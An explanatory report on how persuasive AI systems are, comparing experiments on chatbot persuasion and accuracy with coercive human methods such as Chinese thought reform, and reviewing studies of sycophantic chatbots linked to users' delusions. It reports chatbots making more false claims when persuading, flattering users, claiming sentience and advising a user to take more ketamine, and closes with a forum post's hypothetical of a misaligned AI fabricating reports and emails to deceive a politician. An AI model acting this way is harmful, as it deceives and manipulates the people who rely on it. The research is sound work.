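
### Persuasion and accuracy

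Models tended to become less accurate as they became more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues measured accuracy by using AI models to check 466,769 factual claims from the conversations. Professional fact-checkers rated a sample of the same messages, and their accuracy ratings correlated with the AI's at 0.84. Overall, 81% of the claims were more accurate than not.

When the researchers told the March 2025 version of GPT-4o to persuade with information, the share of its claims that were accurate fell from 78% to 62%. That version was also about 13 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive GPT-4o. Selecting replies with the reward model lowered the open models' accuracy by about 2 points. This is unsurprising, since the reward model predicted changes of opinion and did not penalize persuasive claims for being false.

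The researchers also estimated how persuasive someone could make a system by combining the most effective methods. They used a statistical model to pick the 500 conversations whose combination of AI model, training, instructions and personal information was predicted to be the most persuasive, then measured how far those listeners had moved. They moved 15.9 points on average, compared with 9.4 across all conversations, and those who had disagreed at the start moved 26.1 points. In these 500 conversations, 30% of the claims were inaccurate, almost twice the usual share.

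The evidence suggests that lying more did not make the models more persuasive. As in the debates, persuasion rose with the number of claims, and a model that has to supply twenty facts in nine minutes may run out of accurate ones. After adjusting for the total number of claims, the researchers found no sign that inaccurate ones added persuasion. They also told one large open model to make facts up, and it was no more persuasive than when they told it to use real ones. That test was weak, however, because the instruction to fabricate raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

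A system can become more persuasive without becoming less accurate. Among open models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. Training models to imitate persuasive conversations made them almost 5 points more accurate without changing how much they persuaded. The danger is in training a system only to change beliefs, because nothing in that training discourages it from saying false things.

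### Can anyone train a system to persuade?

Some people doubt that training can make models far more persuasive, because persuasion lacks a good training signal. Models have improved quickly at mathematics and programming partly because a computer can check a proof or run a program, so a developer can score millions of attempts with little effort. No computer can check whether a person has changed their mind. Hackenburg and colleagues accept this premise in their study of single messages, writing that only changes in real people's attitudes reliably measure persuasion.

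The reward model is a partial answer to this objection. The researchers trained it on 56,283 conversations, or roughly 8,400 hours of talk, which is a lot for an academic experiment but little for a company with millions of users. Once trained, it could score any number of draft replies without further human input, and the replies it selected shifted new listeners' views further. So a usable training signal exists, and a university team with a government partner could afford it.

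The reward model is still a much poorer signal than a proof checker. With commercial models, using it added 0.8 points in one experiment and nothing in another. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that these models write such similar drafts that the reward model has little to choose from. They also regard the gains as a lower bound, because the reward model compared only drafts written under the same instructions. A developer could also train the persuader itself on the reward model's scores. But those scores are predictions, and a system trained hard on them may learn to exploit the reward model's mistakes instead of persuading people.

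Replacing listeners with software altogether looks worse. The automated tests that Dementaviciute and colleagues compared produced very different rankings of how persuasive models are, with an average correlation of only 0.25. Claude Fable 5.1 came first on two tests and last on another. Excluding refusals would raise the agreement only slightly. A system trained on one of these tests could become very good at it without getting better at the others, let alone at persuading people.

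Studies also conflict on which kind of training works. Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, trained an open model of the same size as the small Llama and showed its messages to 835 Americans. The version trained to imitate persuasive arguments changed attitudes by 0.3 of a standard deviation more than a version trained only on conspiracy websites. Further training on pairs of better and worse arguments made it no more persuasive. In the levers study, imitation had failed, but learning from listeners' reactions had worked. The smaller, 835-person study deserves less weight, partly because it found GPT-4's messages no more persuasive than a neutral text, which conflicts with most other research.

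The objection is strongest for deep and lasting changes. Every signal in these studies came from what people said immediately after reading or chatting. A developer training a system to replace people's convictions would have to wait months to learn which conversations had done so. Such changes are also rare, so the system would have few successes to learn from. That would slow training, though a developer with enough users and patience could still collect the data.

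### Ten thousand times more computing

Suppose someone builds a model with 10,000 times the compute of the largest models in the levers study and changes nothing else. At a slope of 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, the four tenfold increases add 6.4 points to the 10.6 typical of leading models, for a total of 17. The uncertainty in the slope gives a range from about 15 to 19. Using the slope for open models with identical training gives a total of 18 points, while using the slope for models with commercial post-training gives 12.

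The central prediction is only about a point above the 15.9 that the researchers reached by combining the best existing methods. If those methods kept their full advantage in the larger model, which nobody has tested, the total would be about 22. That could change the result of many elections. But moving a listener from 50 to 72 makes them lean towards a policy without overriding their mind.

These data offer little support for the idea that making today's chatbots bigger will produce superpersuasion, in the sense of persuading most people of most things. They don't justify a stronger conclusion, because the forecast extends beyond the largest model studied by nearly the full range of model sizes in the data. More importantly, the slope describes what happens when size changes and methods stay the same. Methods have changed, and OpenAI's revision of GPT-4o gained more persuasiveness in under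 eight months than the slope predicts for a hundredfold increase in computing.

A believer can add that all the models on the line work in much the same way. They talk to a stranger for nine minutes and do best when they offer a lot of information. If a superintelligent system discovered a different way to change minds, its results would not have to fall near a line based on models that persuade mainly with facts. A sceptic can fairly reply that nobody has shown that such a way exists, and that the psychological techniques in these experiments mostly did worse than facts. Trends cannot settle whether it exists. Hackenburg and colleagues mention theories of communication on which human psychology limits persuasion, but those theories rest on evidence other than these trends.

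The 0–100 scale also limits how large an effect can be. If the control group averages 50, a persuader that brought every listener to full agreement would score 50 points. The researchers chose the issues for their first experiment partly because public support for them was moderate, which leaves room for movement in both directions. The levers line would have to flatten long before it reached 50 points, which would take about 25 tenfold increases in computing, an implausible amount.

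Measured gains in persuasion could shrink even if persuaders kept improving. If agreement on a 100-point scale behaved like a credence, a listener at 50 who received evidence with a likelihood ratio of 2 would move to 67. Three more independent pieces of equally strong evidence would move the listener to 80, then 89, then 94, so the gains would shrink from 17 points to 5. This effect explains little about today's averages, which are far from the top of the scale, but it would matter a great deal for a much better system, because near 100 a very good persuader and an irresistible one would get almost the same score.

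## What have the strongest human methods done to firm convictions?

Human persuaders have sometimes had years with people who could not leave, while the AI systems in these experiments had a few minutes with volunteers who could stop whenever they liked. The successes of interrogators and missionaries set a lower bound on how far a person's beliefs can change. Their failures prove less, since a better persuader might have succeeded. The successes also depended on everything the persuader used, including hunger and confinement, so they don't show that text alone could do the same.

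### Thought reform in Chinese prisons

The American journalist Edward Hunter introduced the word "brainwashing" into English in 1950, translating a Chinese expression that means "wash brain". People soon took it to mean a secret technique that nobody could resist. The real programme behind the word is usually called thought reform in English. The Chinese Communists aimed it mainly at their own population, but in the early 1950s they also used it on Western missionaries, businessmen and scholars whom they had imprisoned as spies. The American psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton spent seventeen months in Hong Kong interviewing people who had been through it. In *Thought Reform and the Psychology of Totalism* (1961), he rejects the popular image of brainwashing but still ranks thought reform among the most powerful attempts at human manipulation ever made.

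The psychologist Edgar Schein, in *Brainwashing* (1960), divides the prison method into two stages, "unfreezing" and "changing". During unfreezing, the guards wore the prisoner down with poor food, cold, lack of sleep and sometimes chains. They stopped his letters and let him read only Communist newspapers. They put him in a cell with Chinese prisoners who were further along in their own reform and thought it their duty to help him reform so that the whole cell could advance. The cellmates denounced him around the clock, for weeks or months, as a criminal who would not admit his guilt. If he was in manacles, he needed them to feed him.

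The prisoner began to change when he noticed that some of his cellmates were sincere and he tried to understand how they saw him. The authorities wanted him to agree that things he had really done were criminal, rather than make up a crime. For example, he might agree that his innocent letters about a trip through farmland had given economic information to the enemy. Once he began to reason like this, his cellmates helped him and gave him company again. Schein adds that lectures and study sessions on Communism had no real effect on Western prisoners until this had happened.

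Even with this much control, the method rarely produced converts. Schein estimates that perhaps no more than 50 Westerners went through the full process. Most of the others were in inefficient prisons or did not seem important enough to reform. He calls it "a rare outcome" for a prisoner to go on defending Communism after release, and thinks it required both an existing predisposition and a very effective prison. Lifton interviewed 25 Westerners soon after their release and revisited many of them three or four years later. He counts only one as a truly successful convert, a Jesuit he calls Father Simon. Most of the 25 ended up more hostile to Communism than before their arrest. Lifton also believes that ideas and fears from prison stayed with them unconsciously, but this claim depends on his psychoanalytic reading of the interviews and is hard to test.

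In *Coercive Persuasion* (1961), Schein, Schneier and Barker studied fifteen Americans chosen because they had experienced the full force of thought reform. Such a sample can't give a success rate, but it shows what kinds of change occurred. Some prisoners signed confessions they knew to be false. Others came out reciting Communist phrases and praising their captors, then began to doubt all of it within a few weeks to a year. A very small number kept a changed outlook, with more concern for the poor and less interest in money and success. As far as the researchers could tell, even these people had not shifted their basic loyalty to the Communists.

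According to Schein, new attitudes lasted if they fitted the prisoner's other values and if people at home supported them. A new belief may need such support before it becomes a conviction, and the prison lost control over that support when it released him. Schein and colleagues suggest that people were easier to influence if, before their arrest, they had been prone to guilt about their privileges, had not committed themselves to a cause or a group, or had known little about how the Communists operated. Seeing a single act of Communist brutality could almost "inoculate" a person, because he would never again find the Communists credible.

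These studies contain much less evidence about how thought reform affected the Chinese. Lifton also interviewed fifteen Chinese intellectuals, but they had left for Hong Kong, often because they had reacted badly to the programme, so his sample largely excludes contented converts. Schein thinks the programme's idealism strongly affected serious young people in China. He also mentions the burst of criticism after Mao invited open debate, and defectors who said that people took part in discussion groups without conviction. A state that can surround people with believers for the rest of their lives might change them more permanently than a prison that sends them home, but nobody has good figures.

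### Prisoners of war in Korea

American soldiers captured in the Korean War received a milder version. The Chinese separated them from their officers, planted informers among them, and made them attend daily lectures and group discussions. Men who wrote pro-Communist essays for the camp newspaper could win extra food. The lectures were often crude. One lecturer told the prisoners that very few Americans owned a car, which they knew was false.

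Schein says there was "virtually none" of the ideological conversion that the American public feared. Many prisoners did cooperate, for example by signing peace petitions or making broadcasts, but Schein thinks most of them were trying to survive. Estimates of the share who collaborated at least once range from 10% to 70%, depending on what counts as collaboration.

The public worried most about the prisoners who refused to go home. According to Korean War Educator, a history website, the enemy interned 7,140 Americans, of whom 4,418 returned and 21 refused to go home, or about one in 200 of those who survived to make the choice. Most of the 21 later left China. Picturing Black History's *Black Soldiers After the Korean War* reports that all but two had returned home by the 1960s, while The Seattle Times' *Surviving Korean War POWs-turned-defectors offer their insights on Lindh* (2002) adds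 that two others had apparently settled in Europe. David Hawkins, the subject of the BBC's *The American POW who chose China*, was captured at 17 and spent three years in China after the war before returning home.

At least one man's change lasted. The Los Angeles Times (1989) interviewed a 66-year-old former prisoner who lived in China and said he was leading "the life of Riley". Red Guards had accused him of counterrevolution in the 1960s, and he had been forced to work as a rag picker. He visited the United States in 1976, felt like a misfit and went back to China.

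However, refusing to go home is a poor measure of conversion. *The Hijacked War*, a history of the Chinese prisoners on the other side, describes how about two-thirds of some 21,000 chose Taiwan over mainland China when they faced the same choice. Many had served in the Nationalist army before the Communists captured and absorbed their units, and anti-Communist prisoners controlled some of the camps by violence. Old loyalties and fear can therefore lead many prisoners to refuse to go home without changing their beliefs.

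The one Briton who refused repatriation, a marine named Andrew Condron, said that he had chosen freely. According to the Historical Association's *Hawksworth vs Condron*, he returned in 1962 and explained that his captors had convinced him that American forces were using germ warfare. The Chinese had obtained false confessions to this from captured American airmen, and sent several of the airmen around the camps to lecture about it. Schein says these lectures usually made a big impression. Bryn Mawr College's *Albert Biderman* summarises a psychologist's finding that interrogators had used isolation, cold, bright lights and lack of sleep, and that the men said whatever would make it stop.

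A soldier who hears officers from his own side admit to a crime seems to have excellent evidence. He is like the neighbour who believed a forged laboratory report. If the lectures convinced Condron, his captors broke the airmen's resistance but only had to deceive him, and his reasoning may have been sound.

### Recruits to the Unification Church

Religious movements have to persuade people who can leave. In the 1970s, many parents believed that the Unification Church, founded in Korea by Sun Myung Moon, was brainwashing their children. The sociologist Eileen Barker studied its British members, whom most people called Moonies. According to the survey catalogue British Religion in Numbers, she collected questionnaires from 224 members, 217 people who attended the church's workshops and 1,621 people who applied to attend.

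The church's main recruiting event was a two-day workshop, where members never left the guests alone and showered them with attention and compliments. The Spectator (1984), reviewing Barker's book *The Making of a Moonie*, reports that 10% of those who volunteered for a workshop joined for more than a week, and 4% were full-time members two years later. Among people who merely visited a centre, fewer than one in 200 were still in the movement after two years, according to a summary quoted in Wikipedia's *The Making of a Moonie*, though its workshop figures differ somewhat from The Spectator's.

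The psychiatrist Marc Galanter found a similar pattern in *Psychological induction into the large-group* (1980), a study of the church's 21-day workshop programme. 71% of the guests dropped out after the first two days, and 9% eventually joined. Those who stayed already felt closer to the group and accepted more of its creed than those who left. Of those who stayed, the people who joined had weaker personal ties outside the church than those who dropped out later. The programme therefore sorted people as well as changing them, and we can't tell from these numbers how much of each it did.

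By Barker's figures, more than nine in ten guests resisted the workshops, which counts against the idea that they were irresistible. But 4% is a high rate for such a large change. Full-time members reorganised their lives around the movement, and Barker (2011) recalls wondering how one of them could be willing to marry a stranger with whom he might not share a language. Critics also point out that the church recruited more systematically at its camp in Boonville, California, than in Britain.

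Barker could do the study only because the church gave her access. She recalls that a member raised the idea with her and that she had to wait about two years to start. A movement accused of brainwashing had a reason to welcome high drop-out figures, so her access is a reason for caution, although Galanter's figures also show high drop-out.

### False memories and false confessions

People tend to trust their own memories more than their political opinions. In the best-known experiment on planting memories, *The Formation of False Memories* (1995), Elizabeth Loftus and Jacqueline Pickrell gave 24 people short descriptions of four childhood events. Relatives had supplied three, and the fourth, about getting lost in a shopping mall at around age five, was invented. Seven people at first said they remembered all or part of the invented event, and six (25%) still did in later interviews.

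Later studies reported very different rates, partly because researchers disagree about what counts as a memory. Julia Shaw and Stephen Porter (2015) interviewed students three times about a crime they had supposedly committed as teenagers, and classified 70% as having a false memory of it. Kimberley Wade, Maryanne Garry and Kathy Pezdek (2018) recoded the data with stricter criteria and found false memories in 26% to 30%. They said many of the others had only believed the crime happened or speculated about it. Alan Scoboria and colleagues (2017) applied one standard to 423 reports from eight earlier studies. They classified 30% as false memories and found that another 23% of people had accepted the event to some degree.

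Even the original experiment is still disputed. Gillian Murphy and colleagues repeated it in 2023 with 123 people and reported false memories in 35%. Bernice Andrews and Chris Brewin re-examined these results and argued that many of the people counted as having false memories had recalled few of the suggested details, and that some may have been describing a time when they really got lost. A fair reading is that a quarter to a third of people will accept and partly "remember" such an event, but far fewer will form a complete, confident memory of it.

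More importantly for the question of overriding beliefs, the suggestion in these experiments rarely contradicted a firm belief, because hardly anyone is sure that they were never lost at the age of five. The suggestion was also plausible and seemed to come from a relative who had been there. When Pezdek and colleagues (1997) suggested to 20 people either that they had been lost or that they had been given an enema, three accepted the first event and none accepted the second.

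Confessions can also change what people believe about themselves. Saul Kassin and Katherine Kiechel (1996) falsely accused students of crashing a computer by pressing a forbidden key. Overall, 69% signed a confession, 28% seemed to believe they had done it, and 9% made up details to fit. The rates were highest when the students had been typing fast and another person claimed to have seen them press the key. All of these students signed, and 65% seemed to believe they had done it. The effect is large for a single lie, but people can easily press a key by accident without noticing, and confessing had very little consequence in the basic version of the experiment.

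Schein and colleagues describe another way a confession could weaken a prisoner. One man confessed to working for an organisation he had invented, because he thought a confession would get him out. It did not, and he never believed the story, but lying and giving in made him lose faith in himself. This kind of pressure affects how people see themselves, and it requires power over what happens to them.

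### Hypnosis

Hypnosis seems like a good test of whether anything can bypass a person's values. In early experiments, hypnotised people reached for dangerous snakes and threw what they thought was acid at a researcher. Martin Orne and Frederick Evans (1965) repeated these tests with better controls. Five of the six deeply hypnotised people did what they were told, as did all six people in a comparison group who were pretending to be hypnotised.

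The people in these studies later explained that they had assumed the researchers would keep everyone safe, and they were right. The studies show how much people will do for an authority they trust, but not that hypnosis made the participants act against their values, because they would probably have done the same things without it. The studies also can't rule out that hypnosis could do this, since no ethical experiment can ask people to commit a real crime.

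### Campaigns and conversations on the doorstep

Ordinary political campaigns seem much weaker than these methods. Kalla and Broockman (2017), in *The Minimal Persuasive Effects of Campaign Contact in General Elections*, combined 40 field experiments on whether campaign contact and advertising change which candidate Americans choose. The average effect in general elections was zero. They then ran nine experiments of their own, which increased the evidence on personal contact tenfold, and the average was again zero. Effects that appear months before an election tend to wear off by the time people vote.

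Voters in a general election know which party each candidate belongs to, and many have supported the same party for years, so a short visit from a stranger adds very little. But an average effect of zero can hide groups of voters who do respond. Kalla and Broockman describe how Working America, a canvassing organization, used early experiments to find such groups. In one state, choosing whom to visit this way gained 5.6 more votes per 100 conversations than choosing by polls and intuition. This supports the argument that a persuader who can choose its listeners doesn't have to be able to persuade the average one.

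The same two researchers also found an exception in which doorstep persuasion lasted. In deep canvassing, the canvasser asks people about their views without judging them, and both sides tell personal stories that bear on the issue. In a field experiment in Miami (David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, 2016), a conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people, and the effect was still there three months later. *Science* had earlier published a study that claimed similar results for same-sex marriage, but retracted it after Broockman, Kalla and Peter Aronow showed that its data could not be trusted. After the Miami experiment, Kalla and Broockman obtained lasting effects in three more field experiments, on immigration as well as transgender rights.

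Those later effects were small, at less than a tenth of a standard deviation, but they lasted for months. Conversations that contained only arguments, with no exchange of stories, had no detectable effect. AI showed almost the reverse pattern: it persuaded best with facts and did worse when told to draw out the listener's views first. Perhaps the stories work because a real person has taken a risk by telling them. The AI experiments also mostly measured opinions immediately, and a method that changes opinions less at first may preserve more of that change over time.

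### Did people evolve to resist persuasion?

One explanation for all these failures is that people evolved to be careful about what others tell them. In *Epistemic Vigilance* (2010), Dan Sperber and colleagues note that communication is risky because speakers often benefit from misleading others. If listeners believed everything, speakers would exploit them until they no longer benefited from listening. People still listen, so Sperber and colleagues conclude that humans must have evolved ways to filter what they hear. Listeners compare a claim with what they already believe, and judge whether the speaker is competent and honest.

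Hugo Mercier, one of Sperber's co-authors, applies this theory to propaganda, advertising and demagogues in *Not Born Yesterday* (2020). He argues that mass persuasion mostly fails, and that when it appears to succeed, people were usually already inclined to accept the message. He also denies that wearing people down makes them gullible, because he thinks people who can't evaluate a message properly reject it by default. The rarity of conversions in Chinese prisons fits this view well.

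The theory is a weaker guide to how people would respond to a much better persuader. People evolved to judge other people, often people they knew, and they judge strangers poorly. The philosopher Kourken Michaelian (2013) objects that listeners are bad at detecting lies, so the honesty of most speakers may protect them more than their own vigilance does. The debating experiments support him, since listeners had almost no idea which persuaders were making false claims. Vigilance also has to let good arguments and reliable sources through, or listening would be useless. A very capable system could therefore get past it if it could look like an honest expert with strong evidence.

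### Conditions that text can and cannot supply

The deepest changes came from persuaders who controlled almost everything the listener heard. In prison, the only people a prisoner could ask for a second opinion were the cellmates denouncing him. Schein considers a unanimous group almost impossible to resist, because three or more people who seem to have reached the same view independently deserve to be taken seriously. But the cellmates were not independent, because the prison had put the same pressure on all of them. A chatbot could imitate such a group by posing as several people, but it can't stop its listener from phoning a friend or reading something else.

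Time helped but was not enough by itself. American soldiers sat through lectures in camps where some spent more than three years, and hardly any became Communists. Some guests of the Unification Church, however, joined within weeks. These recruits had come forward themselves, and many had few ties elsewhere. A text system can look for people like that, and months of daily conversation might give it the time to persuade them, but it can't keep anyone awake or hungry, or make release depend on a confession.

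The memory experiments are the best evidence for persuasion by text alone. They didn't confine anyone, and they relied largely on a written description that seemed to come from a relative. A system could write such descriptions and forge their source. But the experiments worked on a minority of people, and the event was a plausible one about which those people had no firm belief beforehand. Replacing a firm belief is much harder than creating a belief where there was none.

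## What happens to beliefs over months of talking to a chatbot?

Most experiments on AI persuasion tested a single conversation, but many people now talk to the same chatbot every day. Talking to a chatbot for months might change beliefs in ways that one conversation cannot. The most alarming evidence comes from people who developed delusions while using chatbots heavily.

Eugene Torres, an accountant, began using a chatbot for office tasks in early 2025. He had no history of mental illness, according to *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026), which draws on press reports. Within weeks he believed he was trapped in a false universe and could escape only by unplugging his mind from it. On the chatbot's advice, he took more ketamine and cut ties with his family. The Human Line Project, which supports people emotionally harmed by AI, has documented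 almost 300 cases of this kind.

Journalists use the term "AI psychosis", which is not a medical diagnosis, for cases in which people seem to develop delusions over months of talking to a chatbot. Psychosis is a serious loss of contact with reality, and delusions are one of its main signs. Psychiatrists define a delusion as a belief that does not change in the face of conflicting evidence. If a chatbot can give someone a delusion, it has come closer to overriding their mind than any system in the persuasion experiments.

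### What the chat logs contain

The closest study of these conversations is *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026), which covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. An AI model sorted the messages into categories, and the researchers agreed with its labels about 78% of the time when they checked a sample. Nine of the logs contained pseudoscientific theories, such as a method of travelling faster than light, and nine contained discussions of whether the AI was sentient.

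More than 70% of the chatbots' messages showed some form of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users and flatter them. In 37.5% of their messages, the chatbots told users that they or their ideas had grand significance. A chatbot told one user that an idea the user had just described was the sort of thing that becomes intellectual property worth billions. The 70% figure overstates the problem, because it includes messages that merely summarised what the user had said, as a good therapist might. The study also had no comparison group of heavy users who came to no harm, so it can't show that these chatbots were more sycophantic than usual.

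Most of the conversations were with GPT-4o, which is now an old model. *DelusionEval* (2026) tested newer chatbots by giving them conversation histories from 18 users who had been through such spirals. The chatbots still behaved in ways typical of the spirals. This shows that newer models can continue a spiral that has already begun, but not how often they would start one.

### Agreement without a target

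The usual explanation is a feedback loop. *Psychosis in the Age of Large Language Models (LLMs)*, drawing mostly on media reports, describes how people start with practical tasks and move on to personal questions. When they mention a suspicion or a hope, the chatbot agrees and elaborates. They take this as confirmation and commit to something bolder, which the chatbot also supports.

Meanwhile, the person hears less from anyone who might object. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, an article on the safety of chatbots for mental health, describes users who drift towards strange convictions over days or weeks, and lists disrupted sleep and withdrawal from other people among the harms. A chatbot's user may stop listening to outside opinions voluntarily, whereas the Chinese prisons had to cut prisoners off from them by force.

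A much larger study, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), found the same loop. It analysed 1.5 million conversations with Claude, the chatbot made by Anthropic, where the two lead researchers worked, and looked for ones that could distort a user's picture of reality. In the worst ones, Claude treated coincidences and technical glitches as proof of a plot against the user, or agreed that the user was a prophet. Users asked questions such as "am I crazy?" and took each reassurance as further proof. Claude mostly validated what users already suspected and rarely made up facts. Most of these conversations escalated.

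Experiments support the first step of the loop. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), people tried to discover a hidden rule while talking to a chatbot. Its default replies made them more confident but no closer to the truth, much as if they had seen only evidence that fitted their guesses. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), a chatbot with low sycophancy corrected more of its users' wrong beliefs than a highly sycophantic one did. Both experiments used short, low-stakes tasks, so they are weaker evidence about beliefs that people care about. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling* adds a formal model in which even a perfectly rational listener can spiral into delusion.

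All of this can happen without anyone choosing what the user will come to believe. A deliberate persuader picks a belief and tries to move the listener towards it, whereas a sycophantic chatbot strengthens whatever ideas the listener brings to the conversation. *Slightly super persuasion will do* cites "AI psychosis" as clear evidence that existing AI can hack people, but a hacker decides what the hacked machine will do, and nobody decided that Torres should believe in a false universe. His case is evidence that a person's beliefs can change drastically during weeks of text conversation, but much weaker evidence that a system could choose the new beliefs.

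But the loop seems to lead to some beliefs more easily than others. All 19 users in Moore and colleagues' study came to treat the chatbot as sentient, and in all but one of the logs the chatbot claimed feelings or otherwise presented itself as sentient. After a user expressed romantic interest, the chatbot was 3.9 times as likely as usual to claim or imply sentience within its next few messages. A system that did have a target belief could perhaps exploit the loop by agreeing warmly when the user moved toward that belief and coolly otherwise. This is conjecture, and none of these cases is an example of it.

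### How often signs of it appear

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and 0.15% show signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. Platformer, a technology newsletter, calculated that 0.07% of more than 800 million weekly users is about 560,000 people.

That number is very uncertain. OpenAI warns that when a condition is rare, even an accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. A detector that wrongly flagged one healthy user in 2,000 would by itself produce a rate of 0.05%, which is most of the reported figure. The detector could also miss many people who never mention their delusions to ChatGPT. Most importantly, the figure counts people who show signs of illness, whatever the cause, and any group of 800 million people includes many who are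 psychotic for reasons unrelated to chatbots.

Sharma and colleagues, who counted conversations instead of people, found that during one week in December 2025, about one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's sense of reality. This category covers fabricated information as well as confirmed delusions. About one conversation in 2,100 (0.048%) showed signs that the user had actually adopted a distorted belief. Some of these users had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators, and most still held their distorted beliefs.

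The researchers could examine each conversation only in isolation. A belief that grew over three months would appear as dozens of separate chats, some of them unremarkable, so these rates don't measure how many people changed over time. The researchers consider the 0.048% a lower bound, because people who act on a false belief often don't come back to report it.

Users also tend to like these conversations. In a separate set of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential to distort reality got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did those in which the user seemed to have adopted a false belief. A developer that trains its chatbot to earn good ratings could therefore make the problem worse without meaning to. Complaints are also a poor measure of how common the problem is, since people with a new delusion are often happy with the chatbot.

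### Did the chatbots cause the delusions?

People who are becoming manic, lonely or paranoid may turn to a chatbot more, and their delusions may then be about the chatbot. Delusions have long involved technology. Moore and colleagues mention a classic 1919 psychiatric description of patients who believed that an "influencing machine" controlled them through invisible wires. Nobody concludes that machines caused those illnesses, and some of today's patients might have become deluded about something else without chatbots.

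Clinical cases give this explanation a good deal of support. In *Chatbots, delusions, and treatment failure*, Palaniyappan and Krishnadas (2026) describe a 19-year-old man who thought online media were sending him coded messages about a mission. His doctors had diagnosed psychosis and started treatment before he began spending most evenings alone with a chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, Shah and Morrin (2026) describe a man in his 30s whose mania they attribute to drugs. The chatbot seemed to reinforce his delusions and contradicted medical advice. Even Torres had apparently been taking ketamine before the chatbot told him to take more.

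In another case, the timing is more consistent with the chatbot being a cause. *Digital Echo Chambers* (Aquilina, 2026) describes a 13-year-old girl whose parents found thousands of messages to a chatbot, beginning three months before she came to hospital. When she asked about past lives, the chatbot's replies suggested that she had supernatural powers, and she arrived at hospital with delusions of grandeur. But she also had a fever, confusion and a week without sleep, so a physical illness may have partly or wholly caused the delusions.

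Larger collections of cases don't settle whether chatbots harm mental health. Moore and colleagues cite a search of psychiatrists' case notes that found 38 patients whose mental health a chatbot may have harmed. Neither that search nor the Human Line Project's collection of almost 300 cases has a comparison group. *The Parallel Consultation*, a review of how psychiatric patients use chatbots, concludes that such reports can suggest how chatbots might worsen psychosis but can't establish that they do. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* covers 119 articles, and those on "AI psychosis" mostly propose links between chatbot use and psychosis.

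A better test would compare how often psychosis begins among heavy chatbot users and among similar people who don't use chatbots. Changes to the chatbots could also provide evidence. OpenAI estimates that an update to GPT-5 in 2025 cut undesirable replies in difficult conversations about mental health by 65%. If sycophancy causes delusions, fewer new cases should have appeared afterwards, but OpenAI didn't report what happened to its users.

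Cause and selection are also partly compatible explanations. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis* (Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a person's vulnerabilities and heavy use combine with the chatbot's sycophancy and errors to produce delusions. This seems the most likely account of the published cases. A friend who tells a manic person that they are a prophet does harm, even if the mania began earlier. It is still unknown whether a chatbot can produce delusions in a healthy, well-rested person who isn't using drugs. *Slightly super persuasion will do* grants that the people affected so far are probably more mentally ill than average, but expects smarter models to affect healthier people too. None of the figures so far tests that prediction.

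### Trials of repeated use

Randomised trials avoid selection bias because chance decides who talks to which chatbot. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week trial with 1,364 Americans. One group used no AI. The others had 12 conversations about personal problems with a sycophantic, neutral or challenging version of GPT-4o. The researchers chose situations in which the user had done or was considering something unwise, so that uncritical agreement could do harm.

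The sycophantic group were no more certain of their views than the neutral group, although they were more certain than those whose chatbot challenged them. Their intellectual humility (roughly, willingness to admit they might be wrong) did not differ from the neutral group's, and they did not rate themselves more favourably against the average person. If the feedback loop affected ordinary people strongly, this group should have become surer of themselves.

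Some results suggest that people might get less correction from friends and family. Those who used the sycophantic chatbot became nearly as inclined to ask it for personal advice as to ask friends and family, and were slightly less satisfied with their real-world social interactions (5.51 on a 7-point scale, compared with 5.70 in the neutral group). But they spent no less time with other people. In a separate experiment, people who had just talked to the sycophantic chatbot felt less need to discuss their problem further. A person who sees friends as often as before but no longer brings them difficult questions loses some protection against bad advice.

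These results are good evidence that a few weeks of flattery don't delude most people, but they provide very little evidence about rare disasters. If the four groups were equal in size, the sycophantic group had about 340 people. At a rate of 0.07%, the chance that even one of them would show signs of psychosis or mania is only about 20%. The chatbot also kept no memory between conversations, and the trial ended after three weeks, whereas some people in the chat logs exchanged tens of thousands of messages over several months.

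A longer trial did find that a belief changed. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 British adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions friendly, with simulated emotions and claims of lived experience, and others cold and formal. After a month, people who had talked to the friendly versions scored 4.9 points higher out of 100 than those who had talked to the cold ones on the belief that AI is really conscious, though most participants still thought it wasn't.

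In a second group, which had only one conversation, friendliness made no detectable difference to that belief. This suggests that repetition matters, but this group gave their final answers a month later, so the conversation may have had an effect that faded, as it did in the policy debates. Either way, the month-long change is small compared with what AI persuaders achieved in a few minutes, and it happened even though the conversations were about the user's own life or British politics.

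The friendly versions of the chatbot were more engaging at first, but most of that advantage had disappeared by the twentieth conversation. Participants still became sadder at the thought of losing the chatbot, and 23% of them wanted it more over time while liking it less. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) also found that attachment can form quickly. After three weeks with an unfamiliar chatbot, 110 users of AI companions saw it much as they saw their own companions. A person could therefore keep consulting a system after they had stopped enjoying it, which would give it more time to influence them.

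### Trust that a system has earned

A system that is usually right could gain influence in a less unhealthy way, because its users would have good reason to believe it. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, a forum post about future systems that pursue goals their makers did not intend, makes this argument. It argues that people should picture AI persuasion as coming from their best adviser, rather than from the salesman they tend to imagine.

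In the post's example, a busy politician once ignored an AI's warning about an infrastructure bill, and the state had to spend $40 million on emergency repairs. Now the AI tells the politician, falsely, that a longtime human adviser is secretly working against him or her. A think-tank report and a flood of emails from constituents seem to support the accusation, but the AI fabricated the report and wrote or promoted many of the emails. When the politician asks for the opposing case, the AI gives only the weakest arguments for it.

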